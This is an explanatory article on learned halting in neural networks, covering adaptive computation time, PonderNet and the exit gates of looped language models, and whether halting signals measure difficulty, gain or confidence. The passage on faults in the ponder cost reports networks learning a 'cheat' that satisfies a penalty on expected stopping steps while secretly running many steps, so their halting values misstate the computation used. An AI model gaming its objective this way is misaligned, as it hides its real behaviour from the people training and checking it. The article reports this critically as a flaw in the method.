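# Learned halting in neural networks as a form of self-assessment

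## How a network can decide when to stop computing

Learned halting lets a neural network vary how much computation it spends on each input. Most networks run the same number of operations on easy and hard inputs of the same length. A network with learned halting works in repeated steps, and after each step it produces a number that helps determine whether it takes another. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) added a unit to produce this number, and *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) reformulated the method using explicit probabilities. Since 2025, the technique has returned in language models that run the same layers several times.

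A halting signal is any internal quantity that a network uses to decide whether to stop or continue. A student who puts down the pen has presumably judged something about the work so far, but it is much less clear whether a network that stops has assessed its own work, and if so, what it has judged. The answer depends on details of how the stopping works.

### Layers, hidden states and loops

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it using weights set during training, and passes the result to the next layer. The list at any point in this process is called the hidden state. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own hidden state, often a couple of thousand numbers long. After the last layer, an output layer converts that state into a probability for every possible next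 token.

A network's depth is its number of layers, which the designer fixes before the network sees any input. A model with 24 layers uses all 24 whether it is predicting the last word of a nursery rhyme or the last digit of a long multiplication. Graves thought this a poor fit for most problems, because the time it takes to state a problem has little to do with the thought it takes to solve it. Fermat, for example, wrote his conjecture in a margin, but proving it took three and a half centuries.

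Looped language models get round this by applying one block of layers to the hidden state, feeding the result back into the same block, and repeating. Each pass is one step. Since every step uses the same weights, more steps need no more parameters, and the number of steps can be changed after training. The smaller version of Ouro, a family of models from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has a block of 24 layers and runs it up to four times, for a maximum of 96 layers' worth of processing. Huginn, another looped model, repeats a block of only four layers and was trained with a random number of steps averaging 32. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such models from four families, all small by current standards at 1 to 3.5 billion parameters.

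The designs differ in how they receive the prompt, which affects how the loop behaves. Ouro takes in the prompt once, and after that only the hidden state carries information about it. Huginn starts from random noise and receives the prompt again at every step. In both, every step ends at the same place in the network, so the model's own output path can turn the hidden state after any step into a prediction. The trajectory is the sequence of these hidden states, together with the predictions decoded from them.

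### The exit gate and its probabilities

Looping by itself gives a model no way to stop early. Ouro has an extra part for that, an exit gate: a small trained layer that reads the hidden state after each step and outputs a probability of stopping there. It multiplies every number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

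Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Ouro's hidden state has 2,048 numbers, so the gate has roughly two thousand weights, while the model has more than a billion. A layer this simple can compute little on its own, so whatever it responds to must already be present in the hidden state, in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

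The quantity $\lambda_t$ is conditional: it is the probability of stopping at step $t$ given that the computation has got that far. To stop at exactly step $t$, the model must first have passed every earlier step without stopping, which gives

$$p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1-\lambda_j)$$

The values $p_1, p_2, \dots$ form the exit distribution. The model has a maximum number of steps, and the last step is assigned the remaining probability so that the values sum to one.

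Suppose a model may take four steps, and on some input its gate outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three.

| Step | Gate output λ | Probability of getting this far | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 4 | (last step) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The gate's output is highest at step 3, but the network is most likely to stop at step 2, because it has a more than 50% chance of stopping before step 3.

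Zhu and colleagues stop the model at the first step where the running total reaches a chosen threshold $q$ between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.5$, the model in the table stops at step 2, where the total is 0.55. With $q = 0.9$ it stops at step 3, and with $q = 0.95$ it runs all four steps. Lowering the threshold saves computation but leaves less room for later steps to improve the answer. Banino and colleagues instead stop at random, with probability $\lambda_t$ at each step, so the same input can take two steps on one run and three on the next.

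The stopping time, the number of steps actually taken, therefore depends only partly on the network. Whoever runs the model chooses the threshold $q$, and the same gate outputs gave a stopping time of 2, 3 or 4 above, depending on that choice. The stopping time is also a percentile of the exit distribution, which can be far from the distribution's average (2.44 steps in the table). Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, give the example of a token whose average is 3.7 steps out of a possible eight. Because 18% of its probability is on the final step, a threshold of 90% makes it run all eight. To find out what a gate estimates, it is better to look at its outputs as well as the stopping time.

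A network can also stop without a trained gate. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) expresses every policy it compares as a rule that computes a statistic after each step and stops when the statistic reaches a threshold or the network reaches a maximum number of steps. The running total from Ouro's gate is one such statistic. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) test several that need no gate, including the probability of the model's top answer and how much the prediction has changed since the previous step. A rule of this kind, which someone applies to the trajectory after training, is a readout. Huginn has no exit gate, and its developers use a readout that stops it once successive predictions no longer change.

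A gate helps shape the hidden states it reads, whereas a readout leaves them unchanged. As Popescu and colleagues stress, the usual training method weights the error at each step by $p_t$. If the gate puts most of its probability on step 2, training focuses on improving the prediction at step 2. When a model with a gate stops at a sensible moment, that alone doesn't show whether the gate learned to recognise a finished answer or training led the model to finish its answer where the gate tended to stop.

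### Three things the signal might estimate

The formulas specify what $\lambda_t$ does, but not what it means. *LT2* (2026), which describes a faster kind of looped model, interprets its halting probability as the model's estimate of "how likely it is that no further loop iterations are needed". This leaves unclear what the iterations would be needed for.

One reading is difficulty, meaning the number of steps the network needs before its answer is as good as it will get. Graves gives the example of finding a satisfactory route between two cities. A glance at the map is enough for neighbouring towns joined by one road, but a route with two ferries and a mountain pass can take an evening to work out. Difficulty in this sense is a single number for the whole input, and it doesn't change as the network computes. It also depends on the network. If a model makes no progress on a question after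 step 1, the question counts as easy for that model, even if the model will never get it right.

Another reading is the gain from continuing, which is the expected reduction in error from one more step, $\ell_t - \ell_{t+1}$, where $\ell_t$ is the error of the answer at step $t$. This gain changes from step to step. Someone learning vocabulary similarly has to judge whether studying a word for longer will help. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, proposed that people keep studying an item while they feel they are learning quickly and drop it when progress seems to have stalled. Metcalfe and Kornell compare this to foraging, where an animal leaves a feeding place once its rate of intake falls.

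The signal might instead estimate confidence, the probability that the current answer is right. A shopper who adds up a bill in her head and would bet nine to one on the total has a confidence of 0.9. She may have reached the total quickly or slowly, and she may or may not think a second count would help.

These quantities often move together, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice, but they can differ. Suppose the error on an input over four steps is 2.0, 2.0, 0.5, 0.5. The difficulty is 3, since the answer is at its best from step 3 onward, but the gain after step 1 is zero, and a network that stopped there for that reason would miss the improvement. Gain and confidence differ most clearly on problems that are too hard to solve. Metcalfe and Kornell point out that learning can stall because the student knows the word, because she can absorb no more of it for now, or because it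 is too hard for her. The gain is close to zero in all three cases, while her confidence could be anywhere from near certainty to almost nothing. Metcalfe and Kornell were arguing against an older model in which people study an item until they feel they have mastered it, which implies that a person would study an unlearnable item forever.

On a question beyond the model's abilities, a halting signal that tracks the gain from further computation would stop the network early, while one that tracks confidence in the answer would let it run to the maximum number of steps.

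Further computation can change a network's answer without improving it. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) compared Huginn's answers at step 4 with those at the final step on 128 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Huginn had corrected 24 wrong answers, changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another on 30 questions, so about half of the changes made no difference to the score. At the final step, it still had fewer than half of the questions right. A signal that detects whether an answer has settled therefore gives, at best, indirect evidence about whether it is correct.

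### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a signal does estimate a probability. One can then compare it with what happens, in either of two ways that need not agree.

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example of Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a person or model that reports 75% confidence over many trials is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

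$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the number overall. Say a model gives 100 answers. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 45 of those are right, or 75%. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and 22 are right, or 55%. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident by 11 percentage points on average.

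Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the 100 answers just described, the right answer scores higher in about 37% of such pairs and ties in about 48%, so the AUC is roughly 0.61, which is weak even though the model's probabilities were only moderately off.

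A confidence score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, but the calibration error is nearly 0.5 if half the answers are wrong. Conversely, a model that is right 67% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.67 has zero calibration error, but its scores can't help anyone find its mistakes. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration either. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration in the networks of its day had worsened even as their classification errors fell.

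The distinction matters for halting because a threshold rule uses only the order of the scores. If we rescale the scores in a way that preserves their order and move the threshold to match, every input stops at the same step as before. A gate can therefore be good at saving computation even if its scores are useless as probabilities.

When a model samples its stopping step, as PonderNet does, its halting probabilities are accurate by construction, but only as predictions of when it will stop. If $p_2 = 0.45$, then over many runs the input will stop at step 2 about 45% of the time, whether or not the answers are right. Testing whether a halting signal is calibrated requires an event outside the halting mechanism, such as the answer being right or the next step lowering the error.

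### Monitoring and control

Psychologists use the word metacognition for assessing and regulating one's own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided it into monitoring and control, which they compared to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. A higher level monitors a mental process by receiving information about it, and controls the process by starting it, keeping it going or ending it.

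People can base control on poor monitoring. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, participants studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, then recalled 49% of the items. Human self-assessment does not seem to be a single quantity either. Nelson and Narens report only loose correlations among people's judgments of how easy something will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they cannot currently recall.

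An exit gate takes in information about the computation and can end it, so it has at least the basic structure of both halves of self-assessment. A thermostat also reads a state and switches something off, but few people would credit it with a view of its own performance. For learned halting, we therefore need to ask whether the halting signal estimates the difficulty of the input, the gain from another step, or the chance that the answer is right. We also need to ask whether the system uses the signal as an estimate about itself, and whether it can report it.

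## The view that stopping time measures difficulty

The oldest view of learned halting is that a network penalized for computation will use more of it on inputs that require more, so its stopping time measures difficulty. Similarly, people who pay an adviser by the minute stay on the line longer when a problem takes more sorting out, so the length of the call roughly indicates how complicated the problem was.

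Early papers on learned halting describe it in much these terms. Graves wanted a network to use the fewest steps that would solve the problem. Banino and colleagues objected that standard networks use more computation on larger inputs but not on more complex ones, even though dividing two numbers takes longer than adding them. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, extended the idea to single words, arguing that ambiguous words should get more processing than clear ones. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, state the view most plainly, describing the earlier method as running more iterations for harder objects.

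No general procedure can find the fewest steps a problem requires. Graves points out that this would amount to computing the Kolmogorov complexity of the data (the length of the shortest program that produces it), which no program can do. He therefore added a penalty for computation time to the training objective, so that the network learns to trade accuracy against speed.

### Adaptive computation time

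Adaptive computation time (ACT) applies to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and normally update their state once per item. ACT lets the network make several updates before it moves to the next item. A flag in the input marks the first update, so that the network can distinguish a new item from a repeat of the old one. After update $n$, a halting unit computes a number $h_n$ between 0 and 1 from the state $s_n$, using the same formula as Ouro's exit gate.

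ACT uses the number differently. It treats $h_n$ as the share of a fixed total that step $n$ receives, and it stops as soon as the shares add up to nearly one:

$$N = \min\{\,n : h_1 + \dots + h_n \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 in all the original experiments. Without it, the network could never stop after a single step, because the logistic function never reaches 1.

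The shares usually add up to more than one, so ACT replaces the last one with the remainder $R = 1 - (h_1 + \dots + h_{N-1})$. The weights $h_1, \dots, h_{N-1}, R$ then sum to one. The network uses these weights to average its outputs over all $N$ steps, which gives its final output, and to average its states, which gives the state it carries forward to the next item.

The ponder cost of an item is the number of steps plus the remainder, $N + R$. Training minimises the prediction error plus the total ponder cost multiplied by a time penalty $\tau$:

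$$\hat{L} = L + \tau \sum_{\text{items}} (N + R)$$

If the halting unit produces 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on an item, the running totals are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2. The total first passes 0.99 at the third step, so the network takes three steps. The remainder is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which makes the weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the ponder cost is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. With $\tau = 0.01$, this item adds 0.033 to the training loss.

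The cost includes the remainder $R$ because $N$ is a whole number, which a tiny change to a halting value almost never alters. $N$ alone therefore doesn't show which way to adjust the halting values when training makes only small changes. $R$ does change with small adjustments. If the first halting value rises from 0.3 to 0.31, the remainder falls to 0.29 and the cost to 3.29, and enough such increases will make the network stop a step sooner.

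For any step before the last, the full effect of a halting value on the training objective is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,(s_n - s_N) - \tau$$

where $y_n$ is the output at step $n$. Raising $h_n$ shifts weight from the last step to step $n$ and saves $\tau$ for each unit of weight shifted. Training therefore raises $h_n$ when the shift would increase the error by less than $\tau$ per unit, and lowers it otherwise. The halting unit learns from comparisons between earlier steps and the last step the network took. At the last step itself the gradient is zero, and no comparison involves the step that would have come next.

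### What the first networks did

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and on text, training 20 networks from different random starting weights at each value of $\tau$. The networks were very small by today's standards. A cap, usually 100 updates per item, kept them from making too many updates early in training, and the trained networks used far fewer than the cap allowed.

In the parity task, the network receives 64 numbers at once. Between 1 and 64 of them are 1 or −1, the rest are 0, and the network must decide whether the number of ones is odd. A recurrent network with 128 units and one update was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. In the more successful networks, stopping time grew roughly linearly with the number of non-zero elements, which Graves used as his measure of difficulty.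 Networks with too high a penalty took about the same number of steps on every input, and their errors rose sharply on inputs with more non-zero elements.

In the addition task, the network read up to five numbers of one to five digits each and had to produce the running sum. Networks with ACT solved this perfectly at every penalty tested. Stopping time again grew about linearly with the number of digits. In the networks with the highest penalties, it grew by close to one step per digit, as expected from an efficient version of long addition.

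The logic task fits this view less well. Each input held two bits and a chain of one to ten logic gates to apply to them in turn, and the network had to carry the result over to the next input. Without ACT the network got about 20% of sequences wrong, but with ACT and a penalty of 0.01 or less it made almost no errors. Stopping time rose gradually as the chain grew from five gates to ten. But it was also surprisingly high on the shortest chains, and some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. Graves suggests that the networks had learned one method for short chains and another for long ones. If that is right, stopping time depends partly on which method the network uses, and one cannot compare it across methods as a measure of difficulty.

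In the sorting task, the network read between 2 and 15 random numbers one at a time, then listed their positions in order from the smallest number to the largest. ACT halved the error, from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as networks without ACT. They did most of this computation in a burst near the end of the input, presumably when they made most of the comparisons. The burst was higher for longer sequences.

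On all these tasks the experimenter knew in advance how much work an input required, but this isn't known for text. Graves trained a network with 1,500 memory cells to predict the next character of Wikipedia, including its markup. ACT barely changed the error, and the network took few extra steps. But stopping time rose at the spaces between words, and rose further at commas and full stops. It also rose at the opening brackets of markup tags. Graves speculated that the network was using the time to predict the next word or clause, and compared this with people reading at their own pace, who also pause at such boundaries.

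The paper's abstract describes these places as harder to predict, but the character after a full stop is almost always a space. That is easy to predict, so the network did not need the extra computation for the immediate prediction. Graves argues that error and uncertainty measure only how hard the current character is to predict, while computation time can also reflect how much that character matters for later ones.

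The passage Graves used to illustrate the markup also contained two ID numbers. Their digits are close to random, so the network's error and uncertainty on them were high, but its stopping time did not rise. Graves found this unsurprising, since more computation would not have improved the predictions, and he hoped that computation time might distinguish structure from noise better than error does. This evidence comes from two strings in one plotted passage, processed by one network.

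Those digits are the hardest characters on the page in the everyday sense. But they are among the easiest if difficulty means the number of steps before the answer stops improving, because the first guess is as good as any later one. The ID numbers therefore fit the view only under the second meaning, and a short stopping time does not show that the network is likely to be right. The explanation also depends on how much computation would help, and difficulty matters only because computation usually helps more on difficult inputs.

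### Faults in the ponder cost

The results depended heavily on $\tau$. Graves called this a weakness and saw no obvious way to choose a good value unless time and errors could both be measured in, for example, money. When Banino and colleagues repeated the parity task with 20 values of $\tau$ between 0 and 0.02, only a few worked, and even then results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Graves had found low average errors across that range with a longer and differently organised training run, so the method may be sensitive to more than $\tau$.

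The ponder cost also jumps. If the first halting value in the earlier example of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 rises while the other two stay the same, the cost falls smoothly from 3.3 to about 3.01 as that value approaches 0.59. At 0.59 the first two values add up to 0.99, so the network stops after two steps and the cost drops at once to 2.41. An early version of the ACT paper called the cost smooth, until readers including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah pointed out the jumps. Training ignores the jumps because it treats $N$ as fixed and reduces $R$, so its gradient is a biased estimate of how the ponder cost changes.

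As an alternative, Graves tried penalizing the expected stopping step, but networks learned what he called a cheat. The network set its first halting value just below the threshold, kept the following ones at zero, and produced another high value only many steps later. The expected stopping step was then close to 1, although the network had run all those steps. The last step had almost no weight in the averaged output, so the network gave its last output enormous values that dominated the average. The halting values satisfied the training objective but did not show how much computation the answer had needed.

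Figurnov and colleagues developed a probabilistic version of ACT that takes its output only from the step where the network stops, instead of averaging over steps. Each halting value is a conditional probability of stopping, as in Ouro's gate. Training maximizes the expected log-probability of the right answer minus $\tau$ times the expected number of steps. They also showed that this penalty per step is equivalent to a prior over stopping times in which each further step is $e^{-\tau}$ times as likely as the one before, a geometric distribution cut off at the maximum number of steps.

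A choice between stopping and continuing has no gradient, so during training Figurnov and colleagues replaced it with a smoothed random variable that is nearly always close to 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained this way matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy. They also still worked under a much simpler rule, which was to stop at the first halting value above 0.5. Networks trained with ACT lost at least 5% in accuracy under that rule. Graves had expected training to put nearly all the weight on one step, but in these ACT networks it evidently had not. ACT's stopping time marks the end of a blend of several outputs, which need not be when a finished answer appeared.

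### PonderNet

PonderNet also reads the halting value as a conditional probability. The values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would give it a 30% chance of stopping at step 1, 28% at step 2 and 21% at step 3, with 21% left over for later steps. Its training objective is

$$L = \sum_{n} p_n\, \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G(\lambda_p)\big)$$

Here $p_n$ is the exit distribution, $\hat{y}_n$ the prediction at step $n$, $y$ the right answer and $\mathcal{L}$ the prediction error. The first term is the expected error over all the steps at which the network might stop. ACT instead averages the predictions and then measures the error of that average.

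The difference can be large. Suppose the right answer is 1, and a network outputs 3 at the first step and −1 at the second, with half the weight on each. ACT computes the error from the average output, which is 1, so it records no error even though both outputs are off by 2. PonderNet computes the squared error at each step, which is 4 both times, so the expected error is also 4. The cheat that Graves found would fail in PonderNet too, because a huge output at an improbable step doesn't change the outputs at the probable ones.

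Wu and colleagues have since measured how much an average over states can hide a poor final prediction in a language model. They trained looped models to predict from the weighted average of eight states, then took the prediction from the eighth state alone. The loss rose by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte of text, which is most of the difference in loss between their smallest model and one nine times its size. Models trained with a loss like PonderNet's showed no such increase.

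The second term of the objective pulls the exit distribution towards a geometric prior, which assumes the same chance $\lambda_p$ of stopping at every step and so has an average of $1/\lambda_p$ steps. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G) = \sum_n p_n \ln \frac{p_n}{p_G(n)}$$

For a network with at most four steps and $\lambda_p = 0.5$, the prior probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, are about 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. An exit distribution of 0.10, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.09 has a divergence of 0.45 from this prior, while always running to step 4 has a divergence of 2.71. Banino and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01, so these divergences would add only 0.0045 and 0.027 to the objective, and a modest improvement in the predictions would outweigh either.

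They give several reasons for preferring a prior to a direct charge for time. It gives the network an incentive to keep some probability on every step and so to explore different stopping times, and $1/\lambda_p$ is easier to interpret than $\tau$. They also say that PonderNet does not explicitly minimise the number of steps. With a geometric prior, though, the divergence splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G) = (\mathbb{E}[n]-1)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda_p} \;-\; H(p) \;+\; c$$

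where $\mathbb{E}[n]$ is the expected stopping step, $H(p)$ is the entropy of the exit distribution (how spread out it is) and $c$ depends only on the prior. The first part is a fixed charge for each expected step, and the second is a reward for spreading the probabilities out. With $\lambda_p = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the charge is about 0.002 per step, well inside the range of penalties that Graves had searched. PonderNet still makes its network pay for time, and adds an incentive to explore.

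On parity, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and took fewer steps, about three on average. It was also much less sensitive to its settings. It still settled at three steps when the prior average was ten, and it failed only when $\lambda_p$ was 0.9, which pushes the network towards a single step.

The best evidence for the view from 2016 to 2021 came from inputs harder than any in training. Banino and colleagues lengthened the input to 96 elements, trained the networks on examples with up to 48 non-zero elements, and tested them on examples with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT did no better than guessing. PonderNet's average stopping time rose to five steps. Nobody had trained it on those inputs or labelled them as needing more time, so its stopping behaviour had generalised along with its method for computing parity.

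PonderNet's other two tests concern accuracy and total computation more than differences between inputs. One was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about very short stories. PonderNet's average error was 0.15%, against 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, which uses ACT, although both figures varied by more than the gap between them. Banino and colleagues report that solving all 20 tasks took PonderNet 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer 10,161. In the other test, a network stored pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C, and had to infer that A goes with C. PonderNet was right on 97.9% of these inferences and the Universal Transformer on 85.6%. MEMO, a system built for the task, reached 98.3%.

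### Stopping times for single words

The Universal Transformer brought ACT closer to today's looped language models. A transformer processes all the words of a text in parallel, and its layers let each word use information from the others. Dehghani and colleagues replaced the stack of different layers with one repeated block and gave every position in the text its own halting value. When a position stops, it keeps its state, which the other positions can still use.

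Dehghani and colleagues grouped bAbI questions by the number of facts from the story that must be combined to answer them. As the view predicts, the average stopping time rose with the number of facts, from 2.3 steps for one fact to 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. But these are averages over every position in the text, and the spread for three facts was 2.2 steps either way. In the three-fact stories, many positions stopped after one or two steps and only a few continued for longer. Dehghani and colleagues took this to mean that the model had learned to ignore irrelevant facts, which are more numerous in the longer stories.

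In a second experiment, Dehghani and colleagues tested whether a model benefits from choosing its number of steps or merely from taking more of them. They used LAMBADA, in which a model has to predict a missing word that people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. The Universal Transformer with halting took 8.2 steps on average, while the best model with a fixed number took six, so they also trained models that always took eight or nine. The halting model had a perplexity of 142, compared with 202 for eight steps and 239 for nine. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the right word a higher probability. The models hardly differed in the share of words they predicted correctly, which was 19% with halting, 18% with eight steps and 17% with nine.

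Dehghani and colleagues thought that halting might act as a regulariser, a training constraint that makes a model generalise better. If so, the benefit would come partly from training under pressure to stop, and the perplexity scores would not show that the model had matched its steps to the difficulty of each word. On machine translation, halting slightly worsened the results.

### What the penalty decides

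Raising $\tau$ lowers a network's average stopping time without making its inputs any easier, just as every call would get shorter if the adviser doubled the price per minute.

Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto repeated Graves's parity and addition experiments at several penalties in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018). Figurnov, Collins and colleagues had applied ACT to an image classifier in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016). The classifier's largest block contains 23 groups of layers, which the network can run in order until it stops.

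| Penalty τ | Parity, steps per input (Fojo and colleagues) | Addition, steps per number (Fojo and colleagues) | Images, layer groups used out of 23 (Figurnov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.01 | 1.81 | 5.08 | 3.3 |
| 0.005 | 2.03 | 6.74 | 5.9 |
| 0.001 | 2.04 | 11.91 | 13.7 |

Lowering the penalty from 0.01 to 0.001 made the image classifier use about ten more groups of layers per image on average. The standard deviation in the number of groups used between images was only 0.4 at the higher penalty and 2.7 at the lower one. The network with the smallest penalty on the addition task took nearly twelve steps per number and still failed to learn addition.

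Wu and colleagues ran a wider search in 2026 with a small looped language model that could take up to eight steps per token. With the two smallest of their seven penalties, 0.0001 and 0.003, almost every token took all eight steps. With penalties of 0.1 and above, every token stopped after the first step, except at the strictest stopping threshold. Stopping time varied noticeably between tokens only at penalties of 0.01 and 0.03. They conclude that the penalty selects how many steps the model takes, rather than a policy for deciding when to stop on each token.

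PonderNet's prior has less influence when $\beta$ is small, as in the parity network that settled at three steps instead of ten. When $\beta$ is large, the prior can determine the stopping time completely. When Wu and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 1, every token in their model took nearly the same number of steps. An average stopping time of five is therefore little evidence of how hard the inputs were, since a different time penalty might have produced two or eight. Any information about difficulty has to come from differences in stopping time between inputs to the same network at the same setting.

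### Whether the differences matter

A network can be accurate without varying its stopping time, so good accuracy does not show that differences in stopping time are informative. Fojo and colleagues built a network that updates its state a fixed number of times for every input. It solved parity with two updates, after less than half the training that the fastest-learning ACT network needed, and solved addition with three updates per number. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

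On parity, the straight lines in Graves's plots show that some of his networks took more steps when more elements were non-zero. Yet a network of the same kind could handle nearly all the inputs in two steps, so the extra steps came from the method those networks had learned, and the task did not require them. Graves himself had suggested that a higher penalty leads a network to work out the parity of larger chunks at each step. Stopping time might still measure how difficult an input is for a particular network, but it would not measure a property that the input has for every network.

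The image results are similar. Figurnov and colleagues compared each ACT classifier with one that always ran the ACT classifier's average number of layers. The fixed classifier was more accurate at three of the four penalties, by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the two were almost equally accurate at the fourth. However, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) later compared ACT with a fixed three iterations and found that ACT either got more answers exactly right or did equally well with fewer steps.

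A more direct test keeps the same step counts but changes which inputs receive them. Wu and colleagues did this with a PonderNet-style model whose tokens took about three of eight steps on average. They shuffled the stopping times at random among the tokens, so an easy token might get the number of steps meant for a hard one. The total computation stayed the same, but the loss rose from 1.220 to 1.229 bits per byte. This increase was small but larger than the measurement noise, so the model's stopping times did carry some information about which tokens would benefit from more steps.

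The ranking of inputs by number of steps can also survive a change of prior. When Popescu and colleagues replaced a uniform prior with a geometric one, their model became confident in its predictions at earlier steps, but examples that required more operations still took longer. That result concerns the model's predictions at each step, so a gate would still have to learn to detect the differences, which is not always easy. On binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that a PonderNet-style gate often collapsed to stopping at almost the same step for every input, and that the outcome depended on the order of the training data.

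A network can reliably run longer on some inputs than on others without assessing its progress. It could learn to take more steps on bigger inputs without registering whether its answer had improved. In parity, the number of non-zero elements is visible in the input from the start, as is the number of digits in addition. On bAbI, the questions that need three facts come with longer stories. Most of the evidence from 2016 to 2021 comes from tasks like these, where size and difficulty rise together. Separating the two would require inputs of the same size that take the same network different numbers of steps to solve, and an independent way to measure how many steps each one takes.

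## The view that a halting signal estimates the gain from another step

A network could also decide when to stop by estimating how much the next step would improve its answer. On this view, the size of the input doesn't matter in itself, so a network should stop once it has finished even a long sum but continue if it is about to solve a short riddle.

The idea comes from rational metareasoning, the study of how an agent with limited time should choose its own computations. *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, treats a computation like any other action. It takes time, and it helps if it leads the agent to choose a better action. The value of a computation is its expected benefit minus the loss caused by the delay, and the agent should keep computing as long as some available computation has positive value. For example, a traveller who will take the 9:15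 train whatever the timetable shows gains nothing by reading it, however unsure she is about the other trains.

A looped network has a simple choice, which is to take one more step or none. If $\ell_t$ is the error after step $t$, $h_t$ the hidden state and $c$ the price of a step in the same units as the error, the network should continue when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_t - \ell_{t+1} \mid h_t] > c$$

The left side is an expectation because a halting signal that follows this rule is a forecast of the improvement from the next step. The network can't measure that improvement when it has to decide, because it hasn't taken the step yet and, outside training, doesn't have the right answer to compare with.

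A rule that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. When the errors run 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, as in the earlier example, the rule stops after step 1 and misses the later drop to 0.5. Russell and Wefald accepted this kind of short-sightedness as an approximation because working out the value of every possible sequence of computations would itself take too long.

### Ouro's joint training

Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro's exit gate in two stages. During pre-training, the gate and the language model learn together. The model predicts the next token after every loop, and the loss $\ell_t$ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. The training objective for each token is

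$$\sum_t p_t\,\ell_t \;-\; \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The first part is the expected loss over the exit distribution, as in PonderNet. The second part rewards the gate for spreading its probability over several loops.

Without that reward, the gate tends to collapse onto the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate moves probability towards them. They then get a larger share of the training, which improves them further and leads the gate to give them still more probability.

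The entropy reward is equivalent to PonderNet's divergence term with a uniform prior in place of the geometric one. Unlike the geometric prior, the uniform prior does not penalize each expected step. Zhu and colleagues chose it so that exits would depend on the input rather than on a general preference for short runs.

It is possible to work out what an ideal gate would do under this objective. If the expected losses are fixed, the best exit distribution makes $p_t$ proportional to $e^{-\ell_t/\beta}$, and the gate's output at each loop before the last is then

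$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{k>t} e^{(\ell_t-\ell_k)/\beta}}$$

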